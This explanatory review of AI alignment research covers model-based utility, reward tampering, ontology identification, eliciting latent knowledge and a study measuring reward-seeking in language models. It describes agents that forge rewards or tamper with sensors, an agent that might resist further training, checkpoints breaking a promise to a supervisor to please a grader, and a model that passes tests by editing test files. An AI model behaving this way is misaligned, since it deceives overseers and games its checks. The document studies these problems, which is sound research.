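The motive in Claim 12 poses a difficulty for Hibbard's proposal, because his agent has to keep learning and an agent with that motive might resist further training. Such an agent could accept a new model if its reward function changed to match, but someone would have to translate the old goal into the new model's terms.

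Read literally, the equations in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* describe the kind of agent in Claim 13. They assume that the agent will choose all its later actions using its present model and utility function, even though it will update both. Such an agent would have no reason to block the update from motorways to parks, because it would plan as though it would build motorways either way. The inconsistency that worried Hibbard arises only if the agent predicts its own updates, as it might if its model of the world included itself.

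An agent that ignores future changes also fails to prepare for them, so it might pave over the land that the parks would need. It has no reason to protect its model from accidental damage either. Even if the model stays intact, belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's belief states correctly.

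## How to make the utility function refer to the right thing

Hibbard's agent leaves the delusion box alone only if its utility function refers to the right part of its model. Hibbard assumed that the function would include an algorithm that matches the designers' specification to a structure in the learned model. He pointed to research on recognising people and objects, but did not explain how the matching would work.

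### Matching a description to a model

The difficulty depends on what the designers know about the environment beforehand. If they know everything, as in chess, they can program the model themselves and define utility directly over its states. If they know nothing, Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible, because they have nothing to describe. He adds that other designs also require prior knowledge. A designer who defines a goal in terms of observations has to know which observations indicate success. A designer who relies on a reward signal already knows that the environment's rewards accurately indicate what the agent should do.

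Hibbard puts the physical world between these extremes. Nobody could write a full model of it, but designers know that a good model will contain people, businesses, crops and pollutants, and they can describe these in words, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might give John Smith's name and address, a physical description and some photographs. The agent has to find the structure in its model that represents John Smith, and the property of that structure that represents his health.

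Hibbard admits that the match may fail. The specification in his main example, "the environment variable that is not observed", works because that world has exactly one hidden variable. His other example has two, so the same words would fit both. An agent that finds no match either fails or keeps learning in case it finds one later.

Hibbard still expects the approach to work in the physical world, because designers will know enough about it to make valid assumptions and write flexible specifications. He also thinks people work this way, learning a model of the world and then attaching their motives to things in it, such as their mothers. But nobody wrote a specification for people, so their example gives engineers little help in writing one.

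Matching the specification to the wrong part of the agent's model could do more harm than finding no match. Suppose the model represents both John Smith's health and his medical record, and the record was accurate throughout training. Both would fit the specification equally well. If the agent picked the record, it could raise its utility by editing the record while knowing that John Smith was ill. Hibbard's argument that the delusion box offers no gain does not help here, because the agent's utility now depends on a record it can edit.

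### Why valuing states is not enough

Everitt and Hutter put the condition for success into a formula. In their simplified setting, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The resulting state s has two parts: an inner state š, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function d, which turns the true reward into the reward the agent sees. Their Theorem 22 covers an agent whose utility u depends only on the inner state. The value of an action a to this agent is

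V(a) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š)

where B(š | a) is the probability the agent gives to reaching š. The proof is short. States that differ only in their delusion have the same utility, so their probabilities add together and d disappears from the formula. The agent has no motive to choose one delusion over another. Hibbard's two examples meet this condition, because the bits that control the override have no effect on the variable the agent has to guess.

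Example 23 in the same paper shows what can happen without the condition. Let u′(s) be the true score of a state, and define

u(s) = d(u′(s)).

This utility function is a legitimate function of the world's state, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. But it takes its highest value whenever d always returns 1, regardless of what has happened on the board. An agent with this function could have a perfect model, know that it had lost the game, and still receive the highest possible utility.

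Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his utility functions differ in spirit from the ones in their theorem. They report this in a footnote, without his reasons, and reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both. One difference is that the theorem assumes a given division between inner state and delusion, while Hibbard's agent has to learn a model in which that division may be hard to find.

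The condition can also hold approximately. If tampering never changes the utility of a state by more than ε, it can add at most ε to the agent's score, and a modest loss elsewhere would deter it. Everitt and Hutter suggest scoring a state by adding up the scores of its many small parts, so that the sensors contribute little. This method assumes that the agent's representation is laid out much like the world, which a designer may be unable to check.

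### Learning the utility function from reward

Everitt and Hutter's main practical objection to Hibbard's proposal is that designers may not understand the agent's model. The agent evaluates the utility function, so the function has to take the agent's internal states as input. If those states are the activations of a neural network, designers may not know which of them represent the chessboard and which represent the sensors. A trainer who gives rewards avoids this problem by looking at the board and sending a number.

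An obvious compromise is to let the agent work out the utility function from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter use chess to show how this brings wireheading back. Their agent can either keep the game in a neutral position or lose it, and it can make its reward sensor show whatever it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Agent's belief that it is the true one | Neutral position | Agent loses |
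|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (in fact the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the game neutral is worth 0 under either function. The agent currently assigns probability 2/3 to u₁ and 1/3 to u₂, so losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and it ought to avoid losing. But if it lost and set the sensor to show a reward of 1, it would rule out u₁, under which a loss gives −1, and become certain of u₂, under which a loss is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers losing and forging the reward, worth 1, to honest play, worth 0.

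The learning rule is at fault because it treats a forged reward as genuine evidence, even though the agent can predict the forgery. After any reward, forged or not, the agent keeps only the utility functions that fit it, and all of these assign the state a value equal to the reward. The agent therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent.

As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter have the agent predict both the reward it will see in each state and the reward the true utility function would give, and they allow only actions for which the two predictions agree. The agent then cannot expect any permitted action to shift its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy, so it evaluates losing by its current beliefs about the utility function and avoids it.

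Designers still have to supply the candidate utility functions. If these include the function from Example 23, no reward can be evidence against it, because it matches whatever the sensor shows. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too low a probability to matter.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* sets two similar conditions for belief-based rewards. First, the reward function must interpret the agent's belief states correctly, or the agent may find belief states that the function wrongly rewards as success. Second, the belief states must represent progress on the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

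In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view, so its model has to track the real ones. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything it could see, the real diamonds would make no difference to its observations, and its model could drop them. Designers can reduce this danger by giving reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent a reason to seek revealing observations. The paper leaves it to future experiments to determine whether training can also make belief states transparent to designers.

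### From ontological crises to latent knowledge

An agent that keeps learning may have to match its specification to a new model each time its model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose utility function refers to things in one model and which then adopts another. An ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. If the new ontology lacks the things the agent valued, the agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switched to a quantum model, the new model might not contain atoms at all.

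De Blanc tested a solution on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five locations. De Blanc's method searches for a translation between the two models that lets each reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. His program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end.

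A goal in the middle of the corridor would be harder to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations, counting from the left. In the old model, that location was both two steps from the left-hand end and one step from the right-hand end. De Blanc's translation gives the new third location a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth location a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" and wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left-hand end".

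De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also notes that an agent can avoid ontological crises by valuing only its observations, since these keep the same form when the model changes. But such an agent is vulnerable to the delusion box.

Nate Soares later used the name "ontology identification" for finding what a goal refers to within a learned model. Everitt and Hutter list it among the problems they have not yet proved their own agent avoids.

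John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) adds that the designer's description may refer to nothing. People value things in their own models of the world, and they infer most of these things rather than observe them. They also care about how those things actually are. Hibbard, for example, wants his dogs to be well, not just to believe that they are. But a person's model can be wrong. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, there may be nothing in the world for an AI to make happy. An AI that adopts the person's model adopts its mistakes too, while an AI with a better model may find nothing in that model that corresponds to what the person values.

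Wentworth thinks many concepts carry over between different models of the world. Even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. This partly supports Hibbard's optimism about the physical world, at least for specifications that mention trees or people.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how people could get a model to report what it represents when they cannot read those representations themselves. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

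Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, it predicts what the vault's camera will show, and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. That plan might involve tampering with the camera. To predict the video accurately, the AI's model must somehow represent the tampering, so the designers want to find out from the model whether the diamond is still there. They train an extra component, the reporter, to answer this question, using simple cases in which people know the answer.

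Two different reporters would get all of these cases right. A "direct translator" finds whatever represents the diamond in the AI's model and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and in those cases people cannot supply correct answers to train on. If the training data contains human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them.

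Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, since a reporter that simulates a human has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI's model is much more detailed than a person's, translating honestly between the two could be even more complicated. Penalising reporters that use a lot of computation seemed more promising, but they found possible counterexamples to that too. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show how often simple training would produce an honest reporter in practice.

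### Systems that learn their aims in training

Developers of language models reward some outputs and not others, rather than writing a utility function over the model's internal states, and the model acquires its aims during this training. A model trained on a lot of human writing may well represent health or diamonds in a usable way, which would make Hibbard's matching easier. But the model could still pursue something else, even if it represents what its developers want.

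Reward alone may not determine which aim a model acquires. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

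Researchers can already detect some representations of this kind inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite results that Anthropic published in 2026. A monitor that reads the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These methods find representations that researchers already know to look for. If people supplied the training labels for a probe for "the diamond is safe", it would face the same ambiguity as the reporter, because it might track whether people believe the diamond is safe.

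Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents gave users and the grader opposing preferences because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

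To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had learned to please, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

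The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after training on each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
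|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, this checkpoint recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that its grader would check whether the task was finished, and broke its promise.

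Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the original model shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

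This study measures reward-seeking but does not test Hibbard's design, because no designer gave these models a utility function defined over the states of a learned model. Its evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short.

The measurement also depends on the grader in the documents corresponding to the model's own concept of a grader. If they don't match, the change in behaviour may be noise. Højmark and colleagues expect them to match, because it is useful for any capable model to represent whatever scores it. But they warn that heavy reinforcement learning could reshape a model's concepts into forms that written documents describe poorly.
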